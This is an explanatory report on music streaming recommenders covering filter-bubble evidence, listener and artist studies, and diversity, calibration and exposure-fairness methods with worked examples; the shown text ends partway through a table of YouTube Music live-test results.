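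Streaming could produce the widening social gap even if it affects every user equally and no algorithm treats the groups differently. The supplement's figures imply that about 42% of series viewers with a graduate degree streamed series, compared with 12% of those with less than a high-school education. If streaming adds 1.2 genres for each user, it widens the average gap between these groups by 1.2 × (0.42 − 0.12), or 0.36 genres.

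### Wanting new music and playing it

Many Deezer users say they want a balance of new and familiar music but choose less new music than Deezer's algorithms offer them. Shakespeare and Roth found this by comparing how much novelty users said they wanted, were offered and selected. They conclude that users resist algorithmic novelty, which would suggest that listeners do much of the narrowing themselves.

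People may be misstating their wishes, perhaps because it sounds better to be adventurous. But Deezer may also have offered them new music that didn't suit them. Suppose a listener sincerely wants half of their plays to be new, and the service offers ten familiar songs and ten new ones. The listener plays nine of the familiar songs but only the five new ones that appeal to them, so new music makes up 5/14, or 36%, of what they play. If the service chose better and eight of the new songs appealed, the share would be 8/17, or 47%, even though the listener's wish hadn't changed.

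The word "balance" adds to the uncertainty, because one person may mean one new song in five and another one in two. What listeners want may also vary with the occasion, so someone's answer could seem inconsistent with a log made up mostly of music played at work.

Another Deezer study, *Familiarizing with Music* by Moscati and her co-authors, gives some support to the idea that people misstate their wishes. It linked the survey answers of 4,070 users to their plays in 2022. Users rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them and made them want to find out more. The researchers sorted songs into 128 clusters, roughly equivalent to genres, based on which songs appeared together in users' playlists. They treated the first six months of plays as each person's existing taste, then counted the new clusters the person tried in the following week.

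People who fully disagreed with the statement tried about 7 new clusters, and those who answered 4 tried about 8.5. Across all users, stated interest had a correlation of only 0.06 with exploration, so it accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in how much people explored. It correlated more strongly, at 0.19, with the variety of music people already knew.

People may have answered sincerely despite these figures, because one question is a rough measure of curiosity and one week is a rough measure of exploration. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.12 would appear as 0.06, though even 0.12 is weak. A more important problem is that the researchers excluded any song a person played only once during the year, to ensure that people were familiar with the songs in the analysis. Someone who tried fifty unfamiliar songs and returned to none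 would therefore count as having explored nothing. A service that chooses new music badly will produce listeners like this.

There is also some evidence that the new music recommended to listeners is too limited in range. Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth conclude in *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption* that algorithms may introduce more new music than listeners find themselves, but within a narrower range. Someone who hopes to discover a new genre may get fifty unfamiliar songs that sound like their own library. If they skip most of them, a log would show that they were offered a lot of new music and rejected most of it.

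Moscati and colleagues found that people usually enter an unfamiliar cluster through its popular songs, then move towards songs that are less popular but more typical of the style. The first song's popularity score was about 26% above the cluster's average. The score is logarithmic, so if the average corresponds to 1,000 plays, a score 26% higher corresponds to about 6,000. People who expressed more interest in unfamiliar styles started with slightly less popular songs. A recommender that introduces a style through obscure tracks may therefore put people off music they would otherwise have explored. However, the analysis doesn't separate self-chosen plays from algorithmic ones, so Deezer's recommender may have created part of this pattern.

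A better test would offer everyone the same proportion of new music but randomly vary how carefully the service chooses it. If people chose much more new music when it suited them better, poor selection would explain much of the gap. If they kept returning to old favourites anyway, their answers would look less reliable. The test would have to last long enough for people to get used to the music, because in Knight's model an unfamiliar style becomes more enjoyable over the first few hearings. Poor selection probably explains part of the gap, but the evidence so far is indirect.

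### A month of unfamiliar music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, controlled what people heard and tracked their attitudes for twelve weeks. They recruited 110 people in Portugal, Italy and Spain who listened to music for more than an hour a day but seldom to electronic music. The researchers sent participants no recommendations for the first four weeks, a three-minute mix every weekday for the next four, and no mixes for the last four.

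Each mix combined 45-second excerpts from four similar tracks. The high-diversity group heard a different genre of electronic music every day, while the low-diversity group heard trance every day. After listening, participants rated the music and could open a YouTube playlist of the full tracks. Opening the playlist earned them no extra pay, so it was a reasonable sign of curiosity.

The researchers measured openness by asking whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. They also used a timed word-sorting test to see whether people automatically associated electronic music with pleasant or unpleasant words. They analysed the answers of the 94 people who took part regularly.

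| Outcome | High diversity | Low diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the playlist, median per session | 15 | 9 |
| Views of the playlist's tracks, median per session | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Group's total liking score, median per session | 9 | 13 |
| Open to at least an hour a week, at the start | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Open to at least an hour a week, after twelve weeks | 85.7% | 81.9% |

The high-diversity group was clearly more curious. Its members sometimes explored the playlist even after a session most of them disliked, while people in the trance group often liked a session without exploring further. The difference in liking was less certain (p = 0.10). Still, a service that optimised for likes might choose trance every day, whereas one designed to encourage exploration would vary the genre.

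Part of the difference in curiosity may simply be due to repetition, since by the tenth day of trance, another trance playlist offers little that is new, even to someone who enjoys the genre. The statistical test also treated the twenty sessions in each group as independent, although the same people took part every day. A few very curious people in the high-diversity group could have raised its results repeatedly.

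Diversity had no detectable effect on openness. The two groups' final scores differed by 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a standard error of 0.26. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 points lower in the high-diversity group to 0.4 points higher, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Participants heard only an hour of music in total, which is very little time to change anyone's taste.

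In both groups combined, openness rose slightly over the four weeks of mixes. A month later, the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that exposure makes people more open but that the effect fades quickly. This is plausible, but every participant received electronic music, so the researchers can't rule out that people became more positive because they had joined a study about electronic music and answered the same questions repeatedly.

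The word-sorting scores moved towards neutral, which the researchers interpret as people losing both positive and negative associations. Chance could also produce some of this movement. People's scores at the start and end correlated at only 0.34, and on a test this unstable, people with extreme first scores tend to score closer to the average next time.

People did learn something about the genre. At the start, 79% of the high-diversity group disagreed that electronic music mostly used acoustic instruments. After the mixes, only about half did, while opinions in the trance group hardly changed. Average agreement that electronic music was a varied genre rose from 3.02 to 4.21 out of 5 in the high-diversity group and from 3.19 to 3.85 in the trance group. Participants gave both their "before" and "after" answers about variety at the end of the study, so they may have exaggerated how little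 they knew beforehand. But both groups answered this way, so poor memory is a less likely explanation for the difference between them.

### Enjoyment, conversation and boredom

People can enjoy personalised music and still lose some of their interest in music. *The Silencing Effect of Recommendation Algorithms* (Columbia Business School, 2025) describes eleven experiments that Byung Cheol Lee and Gita Johar ran with 2,988 participants in total. They studied formats such as Spotify's personalised playlists and TikTok's personalised feed, and compared people who were very interested in music or short videos with those who were less interested.

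Personalised content tended to increase enjoyment among both keen fans and casual users. But it made keen fans less willing to discuss music or videos in general than they were after non-personalised content or no content, while it made casual users more willing. An average over all participants could therefore hide these opposite effects.

Lee and Johar think fans feel passive when software chooses for them, and so start to doubt how much they know about the subject. Casual users presumably have less confidence in their expertise to lose. The experiments don't concern diversity directly. Also, someone who feels less like talking about music after one playlist won't necessarily talk less about it over a year. If the effect lasts, though, it could make discovery harder for others, because people often hear about new music from friends who are keen fans.

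People may also enjoy each playlist but tire of hearing similar ones for months. There is little reliable survey evidence on this. A good survey would question a representative sample of users soon after they listened, and distinguish boredom with a particular song from boredom with the recommendations as a whole. It would also include people who had stopped using recommendations or left the service, since they may be the most bored.

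The available surveys and interviews mostly address related questions. Reusch, Bomnüter and Ellersdorfer (2026) surveyed 129 Spotify users aged 25 to 34 and found that those who valued the recommender more also reported that their musical taste had expanded more. Knowing more about how the algorithm worked made no meaningful difference. People who are happy with Spotify may answer both questions favourably, so the link between valuing the recommender and reporting broader taste doesn't show that the recommender expanded anyone's taste. The survey could also have missed a small effect of knowing how the algorithm worked, because with 129 respondents a simple correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

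Fair MusE, a European research project, interviewed 36 streaming users, who also donated their listening histories. Some described feeling manipulated by algorithms or locked in to a service by their social connections. The histories let researchers ask about specific plays instead of relying on general impressions. However, 36 people are too few to measure how common a complaint is. Even if they had been a random sample and 12 had complained of boredom, the true share of bored users could still be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

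### What artists call fair

Listeners don't seem to think much about whether recommendations treat artists fairly. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, found limited awareness that women and gender minorities are under-represented. The listeners mentioned gender, language and nationality but seldom connected them with discrimination or fairness. They may care about the issue but not notice it, since it is hard to tell from one's own playlists which artists a service leaves out.

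According to a review for the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, several submissions to a parliamentary inquiry warned that biased algorithms could reduce discovery, make tastes more alike and weaken artists who release their own music. Many creators also criticised the secrecy of algorithmic selection and called for more oversight. People who write to Parliament usually have a complaint, so this evidence shows which problems concern artists but not how many share those concerns.

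For *What is fair?*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed nine artists from Spanish-speaking countries. The topics they identified as relevant to fairness included transparency, popularity bias, quotas for local music, gender balance and how easily new music can reach an audience.

Catalogue size also came up, and it shows how difficult "fair" is to define. Suppose one artist has released five songs and another 200. If a service gives every song the same exposure, the second artist gets forty times as much as the first. If it gives both artists the same exposure, each of the first artist's songs gets forty times as much as each of the second's. Both rules are a form of equal treatment, and which one an artist prefers may depend on how much they have released.

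Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) adapted the same questions for *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, which reports 14 interviews held in the Netherlands in early 2022, three of them with two artists. The 17 artists ranged from self-published local musicians to internationally known artists on major labels, and their genres included hip-hop, metal, folk and dance.

The artists agreed that they wanted more control over which of their music the services recommended and to whom, and that they expected services to actively make recommendations more diverse. They also often considered what listeners would want, and suggested new features that could benefit both groups.

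They disagreed about whether services should adjust recommendations to favour local music or balance the genders. Someone can therefore want more diverse recommendations but oppose a particular rule for producing them.

Which artists a quota for local music covers depends on how it defines "local". All 17 artists in the sample lived in the Netherlands, so a quota based on residence would cover them all. Only four listed Dutch as a language of their lyrics, and most of those four also sang in English. A quota for songs in Dutch would therefore exclude most of the sample, including a folk duo who sang in a language they had invented.

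Gender rules raise similar problems. Nine of the artists were men, six were women and two were non-binary. A target of half women and half men would leave no place for the non-binary artists. Dinnissen and Bauer also point out that a diverse selection is not necessarily a fair one. A service could recommend as many songs by women as by men but put all the women's songs at the bottom of the list.

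The Dutch interviews may overstate how clear artists' views usually are. Before answering, each artist watched a presentation of about 12 minutes on how recommenders work. This made their answers better informed, but it may also have drawn their attention to problems they would not otherwise have raised. The researchers also interviewed only active musicians, so they didn't hear from anyone who had quit for lack of an audience. Dinnissen and Bauer don't present their sample as representative, and neither set of interviews can show whether most artists would support a quota.

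## How diversity and fairness constraints work

Engineers must turn artists' wish for more diverse recommendations into a formula before a service can act on it. Many methods use re-ranking, in which the recommender produces a long list of predicted favourites and a second program reorders or trims it to meet another aim. Other methods change the training data or the training itself.

### Penalising similar songs

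Maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and summaries, builds a list one item at a time. At each step it adds the song with the highest value of

(1 − λ) · rel(i) − λ · max sim(i, j)

where rel(i) is the predicted relevance of song i and sim(i, j) is its similarity to a song j already on the list. Only the most similar of those songs counts. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value puts more emphasis on variety.

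Suppose a listener's three best candidates are two rock songs, with predicted relevance of 0.90 and 0.85, and a jazz song with 0.70. The rock songs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the jazz song. The first rock song goes on top because the list is still empty, so only relevance counts. With λ at 0.3, the second rock song then scores 0.325 and the jazz song 0.43, so the jazz song takes second place. With λ at 0.1, the second rock song scores 0.675 and the jazz song 0.61, so the rock song takes second place.

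A determinantal point process scores a whole set of songs at once. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of a table with one row and one column per song, whose entries are

L(i, j) = rel(i) · rel(j) · sim(i, j)

For two songs, the determinant is rel(i)² · rel(j)² · (1 − sim(i, j)²). The two rock songs score 0.11 together, while the first rock song and the jazz song score 0.38, so the mixed pair is 3.4 times as likely to be chosen. Finding the best set in a large catalogue would take too long, so engineers usually build this list one song at a time also.

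The methods treat a song differently when it resembles several others. Suppose a list contains a rock song and a jazz song whose vectors are at right angles, and the next candidate is a fusion track whose vector lies exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each is 0.71, so maximal marginal relevance applies a moderate penalty. The determinant drops to zero, because the track's vector is a combination of two vectors already on the list. The determinant therefore counts the track as adding no diversity, though a listener who likes fusion might disagree.

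Neither method guarantees each listener a minimum of variety. Logé (2025) proposes such a minimum in *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*. Logé adds up the distances between all pairs of items on a list and divides the total by the largest total possible for a list of that length. If the result is below a threshold, the program replaces the item closest to the others with the most distant item whose predicted rating is at least as high as the lowest on the original list. If no replacement helps, the program gradually accepts lower ratings. Logé has yet to test the method or choose a threshold.

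### Matching the mix of past listening

These methods reward variety but don't aim for a particular mix. For someone who plays 70% rock and 30% jazz, the most diverse list of those two genres is split evenly, and adding a genre they never play would make it more diverse still. Calibration instead matches the list's mix to that of the person's past consumption. According to the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), most later studies follow the version that Steck (2018) developed in a paper of the same title.

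Steck, who worked at Netflix, observed that a system built for accuracy can drop a user's lesser interests completely. If the only information available is that a listener plays 70% rock and 30% jazz, predicting rock every time is right 70% of the time. Predicting rock 70% of the time and jazz 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Data on individual titles may not help. In a large collection of film ratings, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth most popular. Someone who prefers romance to action by 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1, is therefore more likely to watch the tenth most popular romance than the most popular action film, so all ten places in a list of recommendations go to romances.

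Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

C = Σ p(g) · ln[ p(g) / q̃(g) ]

q̃(g) = 0.99 · q(g) + 0.01 · p(g)

where p(g) is genre g's share of past plays and q(g) its share of the recommended list. C is 0 when the two mixes match. The second line adds 1% smoothing, without which the divergence would be infinite whenever the list left out a genre that the listener plays.

For the rock and jazz listener, a list of ten rock songs has smoothed shares of 0.997 and 0.003. The divergence is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.003), or about 1.13. It falls to 0.03 with eight rock and two jazz songs, 0 with seven and three, and 0.02 with six rock and four jazz. The measure therefore penalises a list slightly less for including too much of the smaller taste than for including too little. When a genre is missing, the divergence depends heavily on the smoothing. With 0.1% smoothing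 instead of 1%, the all-rock list would score 1.82.

The program then looks for the list with the highest value of

(1 − λ) · S − λ · C

where S is the total predicted relevance of the songs. Suppose every rock song has a predicted relevance of 0.8 and every jazz song 0.7. The last three columns show the value of the formula for different weights.

| List | S | C | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
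| 10 rock | 8.0 | 1.13 | 6.17 | 3.43 | −0.22 |
| 9 rock, 1 jazz | 7.9 | 0.15 | 6.29 | 3.88 | 0.66 |
| 8 rock, 2 jazz | 7.8 | 0.03 | 6.23 | 3.89 | 0.76 |
| 7 rock, 3 jazz | 7.7 | 0 | 6.16 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

When λ is 0, the all-rock list scores highest. The top-scoring list includes one jazz song at 0.2 and two at 0.5, and at 0.9 it matches the listener's 70/30 mix.

A real catalogue allows too many lists to compare them all, so the program starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the song that improves the value most. Steck argues, using an equivalent formula, that this shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) disputes this guarantee because, with some position weights, the shortcut can end with a negative value even though a list with a positive value exists.

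Steck tested calibration on about 10 million film plays by 140,000 users. Recall is the share of a user's hidden plays that appear in the recommended list, so higher is better. Lower divergence means better calibration.

| λ | Recall, top 10 | Divergence, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Divergence, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
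| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 | 0.084 | 0.460 | 0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

A small calibration weight did not measurably reduce recall. At a weight of 0.99, Steck's default, recall fell by 10% for lists of 50 and by 57% for lists of ten. Steck therefore suggests a small weight at the top of the list and a larger one further down. Calibration helped most with minor interests. Among the 10% of users whose recommendations least matched their past viewing, documentaries made up about 3% of that viewing and almost none of the uncalibrated recommendations.

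### Correcting for popularity

The same method works for popularity. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) divides items into popularity groups and matches the recommendations to each user's mix of hits and obscure items. It replaces Steck's measure with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two mixes with their average and needs no smoothing. If 70% of a listener's plays are hits and every recommendation is a hit, the divergence is 0.12. Schirmer and colleagues object that the measure is symmetric, so it can't distinguish recommendations that are too popular from ones that are too obscure.

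Engineers can also correct the data before the system learns from it. One common approach gives each play a weight that falls with the song's popularity,

w(i) = 1 / n(i)^γ

where n(i) is the number of times that people have played song i. Suppose a hit has 10,000 plays and an obscure song has 100. With γ at 0, every play counts equally and the hit has 100 times as much influence on training. With γ at 0.5, a play of the hit counts 0.01 and a play of the obscure song 0.1, so the ratio falls to ten to one. With γ at 1, the two songs have equal influence.

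Full correction assumes that the hit's lead comes entirely from exposure rather than quality. It also magnifies the effect of accidental plays. With γ at 1, a single play of the obscure song counts as much as 100 plays of the hit, even if the listener had left the room. Schirmer and colleagues describe related methods that balance popular and obscure items in the training sample, or penalise the model when its predictions rise with popularity.

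A simpler correction leaves the model unchanged and divides each predicted score by 1 + α · pop(i), where pop(i) is the song's popularity divided by that of the most popular song. Suppose the most popular song in the catalogue scores 0.90, and a song with 1% of its popularity scores 0.60. With α at 1, the hit drops to 0.45 and the other song to 0.59, so the less popular song ranks higher. With α at 0.2, the hit drops only to 0.75 and still ranks higher.

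A uniform correction like this fails people who want more hits, so Schirmer and colleagues built one that varies from person to person. They fed their model artificial histories, some of popular items and some of obscure ones, and took the average difference between the internal activations for the two sets as a "popularity direction". For each user, the method estimates whether the recommendations are too popular or too obscure, and shifts the activations along that direction by a matching amount. On the film, beer and location data, the recommendations matched people's taste for popularity more closely and kept their quality.

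Training can also target narrowness directly. Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, sort users and items into communities based on who chose what. In data from the location-sharing network Gowalla, 78% of the places in users' histories belonged to their own community, compared with 90% of the top 20 recommendations. To reduce this concentration, they train a second network to guess the community from each vector, while the recommender learns vectors that make guessing harder. They report that this worked and preserved recommendation quality. However, a listener could still hear a narrow range of music, because all the new items could come from one other community.

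### Sharing out exposure

The number of people who notice a recommendation matters most to the artist, and attention falls steeply down a list. A common approximation gives each rank a weight of 1/log₂(1 + rank). Suppose four artists are almost equally relevant to a listener.

| Rank | Predicted relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

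The first two artists average 0.82 exposure and the other two 0.47. A difference of about 1% in predicted relevance produces a 43% difference in exposure, which recurs in every list with the same order.

If the service puts the second pair on top in half of its lists, both pairs average 0.64. The total relevance of the lists, weighted by position, falls by less than 0.2%. The service should also swap the artists within each pair. Otherwise, the artist who always comes first in a pair will average 0.75 and the other 0.53.

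Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, turned this idea into a general method. Let P(i, j) be the probability that artist i appears at rank j, and v(j) the weight of that rank. The artist's exposure is then

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(i, j) · v(j)

A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the probabilities that give users the most relevant lists on average while meeting a chosen fairness condition. The service then converts these probabilities into a set of fixed orders, each with its own probability of being chosen. It picks one at random for each user and preferably keeps it if the user repeats the request.

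Singh and Joachims give three examples of fairness conditions.

| Condition | What must be equal for both groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Average exposure |
| Disparate treatment | Average exposure divided by average relevance |
| Disparate impact | Average expected clicks divided by average relevance |

Demographic parity gives both pairs of artists an average exposure of 0.64. The disparate treatment condition gives the first pair 0.644 and the second 0.636, which the service can achieve by putting the first pair on top in 51% of lists.

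Demographic parity lowers ranking quality more when the groups differ more in relevance. In one of Singh and Joachims' examples, an employer sees three male applicants followed by three female applicants who are almost as relevant. The paper puts the women's shortfall in exposure at 30%, although its own position weights imply 45%. Demographic parity removed the gap and lowered the ranking's quality score by only 0.4%. But parity ignores relevance, so it would produce the same order even if the women were almost irrelevant to the job, and the quality score would fall much further. In the music example, if the second pair's relevance were 0.20 instead of 0.79, parity would reduce the lists' weighted relevance by 14%.

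The disparate treatment condition would then be impossible to meet. The first pair would deserve four times as much exposure as the second, but would get only 1.75 times as much even if it were always ranked at the top. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more candidates to the list, which widens the range of possible exposure.

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply a similar principle to individuals, so their method needs no group labels. It keeps a running total of the attention that each artist has received and the relevance the system has predicted for them, both on the same scale. Unfairness is the sum of the gaps,

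Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

where Aᵢ is artist i's total attention and Rᵢ their total relevance. In the first list of four, the top artist gets 39% of the attention with 25% of the relevance, while the last gets 17% with almost the same relevance. The next time these artists appear together, the method can reverse their order to reduce the gaps.

A minimum quality score limits how far the method can reorder a list. Biega and colleagues score each reordered list by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit for relevant items near the top and divides the total by the best possible score. A minimum of 1 allows the method to swap only artists with equal relevance, and a minimum of 0 allows any order. Putting the second pair above the first gives an nDCG of 0.996, so a minimum of 0.99 would permit it.

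### Moving male artists down the list

In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) tested a much simpler rule for gender. They used two Last.fm datasets and considered only solo artists whom MusicBrainz lists as male or female. In the larger dataset, female artists made up 25.3% of users' past listening and 25.4% of the artists that a matrix factorisation algorithm recommended, so by share the algorithm reproduced the imbalance without amplifying it.

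The order of the lists looked much less equal. On average, the first man appeared at position 1.6 and the first woman at 7.8. In the other collection, the averages were 1.7 and 9.3.

Differences in taste could explain much of this gap. Suppose half of all listeners get long lists with 45% women and the other half get lists with 5% women, each in random order. Women make up 25% of recommendations overall, but the first woman appears at position 11 on average (2.2 in the first group and 20 in the second), while the first man appears at 1.4. A large gap can therefore arise even if no list places women lower than men. Ferraro and colleagues compared the algorithm with random recommendations, under which the first woman appeared at position 4.3, but that comparison does not account for listeners' tastes.

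A group's share of recommendations can also be misleading. When the researchers recommended the most popular songs, women held 67% of the places in listeners' top 100. But only 130 different tracks by women appeared across all the lists, compared with 18,825 under matrix factorisation.

Their rule moves every male artist down by a fixed number of places, called λ. If λ is 7, a woman ranked seventh behind six men moves ahead of all of them, because they drop to places 8 to 13. The team made the rule gradual because some artists they had interviewed expected listeners to resist a sudden change.

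The researchers then simulated 20 rounds of retraining. In each round, every user played all ten recommended artists, and the algorithm learned from the new plays. With λ at 7, the gap between the first man and the first woman roughly closed, and women's share of recommendations rose to almost two percentage points above their share of the original listening. With λ at 20, it rose to more than six points above. The nDCG score fell by 2.2% on average with λ at 5, 4.9% at 7, 6.7% at 10 and 15.0% at 20.

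Equal prominence was therefore possible with very unequal numbers, since women still held only about 27% of places when λ was 7. The rule also changed the recommendations less in later rounds, because the retrained algorithm began to recommend more women by itself. The feedback loop could thus reinforce the correction. However, the simulated users accepted every recommendation, so their behaviour was bound to change. Real listeners might skip the unfamiliar artists, and the next round of training would then count those skips against the artists.

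In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer later varied how the simulated users chose. The re-ranking strategy affected fairness over time more than the model of user choice did, so the result depends less on one assumption about listeners, though it still comes from a simulation.

### What the rules take for granted

Calibration treats past listening as the right target, even if an earlier recommender narrowed it. In the worked example of a feedback loop, a listener who liked two genres in a 60/40 ratio was playing them 84/16 after two months because of the service's choices. Calibrating the service at that point would preserve the 84/16 split. Logé raises a similar objection to methods that infer people's appetite for variety from their history, since someone in a filter bubble has had little opportunity to show any.

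Steck acknowledges the problem and recommends mixing the listener's history with a broader target,

p̄(g) = β · p₀(g) + (1 − β) · p(g)

where p₀(g) gives every genre some weight. With four genres weighted equally and β at 0.2, the 70/30 listener's target becomes 61% rock, 29% jazz, 5% folk and 5% classical. A list of 20 would contain about twelve rock songs, six jazz songs and one of each of the others. The listener can now discover folk, but the formula gives no guidance on how large β should be.

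Calibrated recommendations also depend on how much of a user's history the system uses. Lin (2024) describes a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then turned to historical novels and finally to science fiction. Recommendations calibrated to all ten years would be mostly thrillers, which the reader may no longer want.

Variety for listeners doesn't necessarily help small artists, since individual and collective diversity can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 people all play 70% rock and 30% jazz, and a service gives each of them the same seven rock hits and three jazz hits. Every list is perfectly calibrated to its listener's mix of genres, but ten songs fill all 10,000 places. Singh and Joachims similarly distinguish diversity methods, which serve the user, from exposure rules, which give rights to whoever is being ranked.

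Fairness rules for groups of artists also require labels showing who belongs to each group. Ferraro and colleagues could assign a gender to 64,745 of the roughly three million artists in a collection, and Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond two genders a massive obstacle. A service that corrects only for the artists it can label may do nothing for the rest or push them down the list.

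Someone also has to set the target share. Women made up 23% of the labelled artists in that collection and received 25% of the listening, but they are about half of the population. Demographic parity, which equalises average exposure between groups, would give women about a quarter of the exposure if they were a quarter of the candidates. Raising their share to half would give the average woman three times as much exposure as the average man. The formulas can enforce any of these targets but provide no basis for choosing one, and artists disagree about quotas.

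Setting each artist's fair share of exposure by predicted relevance avoids a quota but carries over any error in the predictions. Singh and Joachims point out that a slight advantage in relevance may come from a few biased users. If a recommender underrates new artists because it has little data on them, making exposure proportional to predicted relevance will preserve their disadvantage.

The position weights are assumptions too. *What's in a Query* (2025) uses the same logarithmic curve and assumes that attention depends only on rank. But *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items attract more attention than their position would suggest, so a song with a bright album cover could get more attention than its weight implies. The curve fits a smart speaker even less well, because someone who stops after three songs has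 given the fourth no exposure, while the curve assigns it 0.43.

A rule that works on today's list may also fail after retraining. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue that a constraint applied at a single point in time leaves the feedback loop running, so the imbalance can return. Few researchers have tested for this. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* identified only 24 studies that tested a remedy through repeated retraining or on a live service. Of the 24, three used methods that adjust the recommender's output, as re-ranking does, and fewer than a third measured both fairness and performance.

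### Does variety cost accuracy?

Steck's results and *Break the Loop* both show accuracy falling as the constraint gets stronger. This is almost inevitable when a program starts with the list that scores best on accuracy and then changes it. It is less certain how large the loss is and whether listeners would notice.

Correcting the list too late may cause some of the loss in accuracy. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) concludes that methods built into training usually lose less accuracy than methods that re-rank the output. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* found, as Kowald and colleagues did, that algorithms with less popularity bias were not necessarily less accurate, so a service might also reduce the bias just by choosing a different algorithm.

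A deeper objection concerns the definition of accuracy. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) points out that standard measures add up the value of every item on a list, although a user may choose only one. The paper works through Steck's example on that basis. Suppose someone wants rock with a probability of 70% and jazz with a probability of 30%, and will play only the best song in the genre they want. If the songs' values follow an exponential distribution, which has many modest values and a few high ones, the expected value of the best of n songs is proportional to

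1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The tenth rock song therefore adds only 0.7 × 1/10, or 0.07, while the first jazz song adds 0.3.

| List | Expected number of songs in the wanted genre | Expected value of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rock | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 8 rock, 2 jazz | 6.2 | 2.35 |
| 7 rock, 3 jazz | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 6 rock, 4 jazz | 5.4 | 2.34 |

The all-rock list looks best when every song counts, but when only the song the listener plays counts, the calibrated list is best, and 15% better than the all-rock list. On this view, diversity lowers the standard accuracy score without making the list less valuable to the listener.

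The argument suits a home page, where people pick one of several suggestions. It is weaker for an automatic playlist, which plays one song after another. Someone in the mood for rock would have to skip or sit through the three jazz songs, so total enjoyment matters more than enjoyment of the best song. The exact 7:3 result also depends on the exponential distribution and on the listener recognising the best song.

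De Pasquale and colleagues add that distributing exposure evenly could benefit a service over time by keeping users satisfied and preventing creators from leaving. A test on past data would miss these gains. It would also miss some immediate ones, because the old recommender influenced what people heard when the hidden plays were recorded. If that recommender never offered someone jazz, a jazz recommendation will usually count as a mistake, even if the listener would have enjoyed it.

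## What happened when remedies were tested on live services

A remedy that works on past data can fail on a live service, because the rest of the system reacts to it. Ranganathan and colleagues ran what is probably the broadest published test on a music service, trying six changes and one combination on YouTube Music's home page. Each version reached millions of visitors a day, and most ran for two weeks against the same unmodified control. Deezer and Spotify have published narrower tests, and some of Spotify's best-known results come from past data rather than live tests.

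### Six changes to one home page

The YouTube Music team wanted people to hear more new releases and more novel music. New releases are songs and albums that came out in the past seven days. Novel music is anything the listener hasn't played on the service before, even if it came out in 1975.

The team tested changes at four layers of the system. At the serving layer, engineers adjust the list after the model has scored each item. One version raised the scores of recent releases by a multiplier. Another mixed items of different ages in the list, as the service already does with artists.

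Engineers can also change the training data. The model learns from the past 28 days, so a song released this week has plays only in the last quarter of that period. One version therefore gave recent days more weight. The team also tried inverse propensity scoring, which gives more weight to examples the system was unlikely to produce. In their variant, before any cap on the weights, an item with a predicted click rate of 1% would count ten times as much as one with 10%. Training became unstable, so they never tested this method on live users.

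The change to the model's architecture corrected for an item's position on the page. For example, people might click a familiar song at the top 10% of the time and an unfamiliar song in tenth place 5% of the time. If moving from tenth place to the top multiplies the odds of a click by 2.5, people would click the unfamiliar song about 12% of the time there, so it is the better recommendation. During training, a small extra network learns how much position and type of device affect clicks. The service leaves this network out when it ranks items for users.

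Exploration means showing or studying items that the model has little data on. The team added a component that estimates the uncertainty in the model's predicted chance of a click for each item. One version raised the scores of uncertain items, and another gave uncertain examples more weight in training. A third version calculated the uncertainty but did not use it.

The table shows the change from the control group. Results in brackets were not statistically significant. A fall in repetition is an improvement.

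| Change | New releases, first day | New releases, seven days | Novel music | Artist diversity | Home page engagement | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for recent releases | (−0.74%) | (−0.72%) | (−0.26%) | (−0.09%) | −0.28% | −0.32% |
| Spread across release ages | (+1.15%) | (+0.38%) | (−0.06%) | −1.17% | (+0.05%) | +0.22% |
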